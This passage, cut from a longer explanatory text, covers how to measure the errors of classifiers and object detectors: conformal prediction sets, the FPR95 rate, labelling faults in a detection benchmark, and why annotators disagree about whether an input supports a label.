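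They also warn against treating sets with one label as the reliable answers, because the guarantee does not apply to those sets on their own. With only two labels, a system could meet a 90% guarantee by returning both labels for 90% of patients and a single wrong label for the other 10%, so every single-label answer would be wrong. A shop that wants reliable single labels should use a threshold and measure the error rate among the answers that pass it. Conformal sets are more useful when someone can act on a shortlist, such as a clerk choosing between two teams.

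### Known objects in the "unknown" pictures

The share of strays that a filter accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of valid inputs is called its false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, or FPR95:

FPR95 = strays accepted / all strays

The shop's threshold accepts 700 of the 800 valid messages, or 87.5%. To accept 760, or 95%, the shop would have to lower the threshold. If the classifier then also labelled 90 of the 200 strays, its FPR95 would be 45%.

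Fixing the true-positive rate makes filters easier to compare, but a low FPR95 does not show that the accepted valid messages got the right labels. A classifier that confused billing with returns every time could have the same FPR95 as a perfect one. FPR95 also doesn't depend on how common strays are, so to estimate how many will be accepted, the shop has to multiply it by the number of strays it expects.

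For object detectors, the result depends heavily on the test pictures. A widely used benchmark assumes that its "unknown" pictures contain no object from the known classes, so it counts every detection in them as false. Wu and colleagues checked 1,852 of these pictures with a separate detector that recognizes more than 500 classes, and found 220 objects from known classes in 104 of the pictures. These objects made up 12.75% of the detections by a detector trained on everyday photographs and 13.77% of those by one trained on driving scenes. They estimate that counting correct detections of these objects as false raised FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for the everyday detector and by 5.58 for the driving one.

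The pictures of known objects had the opposite fault, since about 17% of the driving scenes and 9% of the everyday photographs also contained unmarked unknown objects. If a detector mistook a camel for a horse and the filter rejected that detection, the benchmark counted the rejection as a mistake. The tester then had to loosen the filter to reach 95% acceptance, and the looser filter let through more unknown objects elsewhere.

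Unusual examples of known objects loosen the filter in the same way. After Wu and colleagues removed atypical objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, the FPR95 of one filter fell from 54% to 45%. They recommend reporting both figures. The higher one may be more realistic, because real inputs will also include odd-looking birds.

Wu and colleagues used another detector to find these faults, which also makes mistakes, so their percentages are estimates. Montoya and colleagues inspected pictures from the same benchmark by hand and also found known classes in them, including people and parts of people. "Dining table" was a known class, but the annotators had marked only the spoons, knives, glasses and food in several pictures of laid tables.

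These mistakes make detectors look worse than they are, but the benchmark can also make them look better. If a detector misses a camel, the filter has no detection to judge, so the miss doesn't affect FPR95. Montoya and colleagues found that one driving detector reported nothing in 59% of the pictures in one test set, so its FPR95 there was based on the other 41%. This is acceptable for measuring hallucination in the narrow sense, since a detector that reports nothing asserts nothing, but a car could still hit the camel its detector missed.

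### Who decides what counts as evidence

Every rate that involves missing support depends on someone's judgement of whether an input supports a label, but the test set records only the decision. Larson and colleagues asked online workers to write requests that the assistant could not handle, and only about 69% of what they wrote fell outside its 150 categories. People who knew the categories well had to check each request. The judgement can be even less certain for absent objects. Kayhan and colleagues say that marking where a missing bicycle part would have been was partly guesswork.

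The shop's clerks could disagree about "It still doesn't work". One might call it a stray because the text names no subject. Another might look up the customer, find an open return and label the message "returns". Both can be right, because they are answering different questions. The customer's records show which team should get the message, and therefore whether a label is correct. But the classifier receives only the text, so whether its label had support depends on the text alone.

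The shop therefore has to write down, before the test, what the classifier may use as evidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* makes this easier for scientific claims by giving the system specified evidence with each claim. For the shop, the rule might say that a label has support if a clerk who reads only the message would choose it over the other three and over "none of these". The people who run the shop should choose the rule, since they know what each team handles and have to deal with the mistakes. A vendor could choose a rule that doesn't count many of its classifier's errors.

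Clerks will disagree less under a clear rule, but they will still disagree, so at least two should judge the same messages without seeing each other's answers or the classifier's. Suppose the first clerk marks the 200 strays used above, and the second thinks 15 of the 60 strays with a label were valid messages with the right label. The unsupported-label rate is then 30% (60/200) by the first clerk's marks and 24% (45/185) by the second's. The error among answers is 12.5% by the first clerk's marks and 10.5% by the second's. If a competing classifier had an unsupported-label rate of 27% by the first clerk's marks, the two classifiers would differ by 3 percentage points, while the two clerks differ by about 6.
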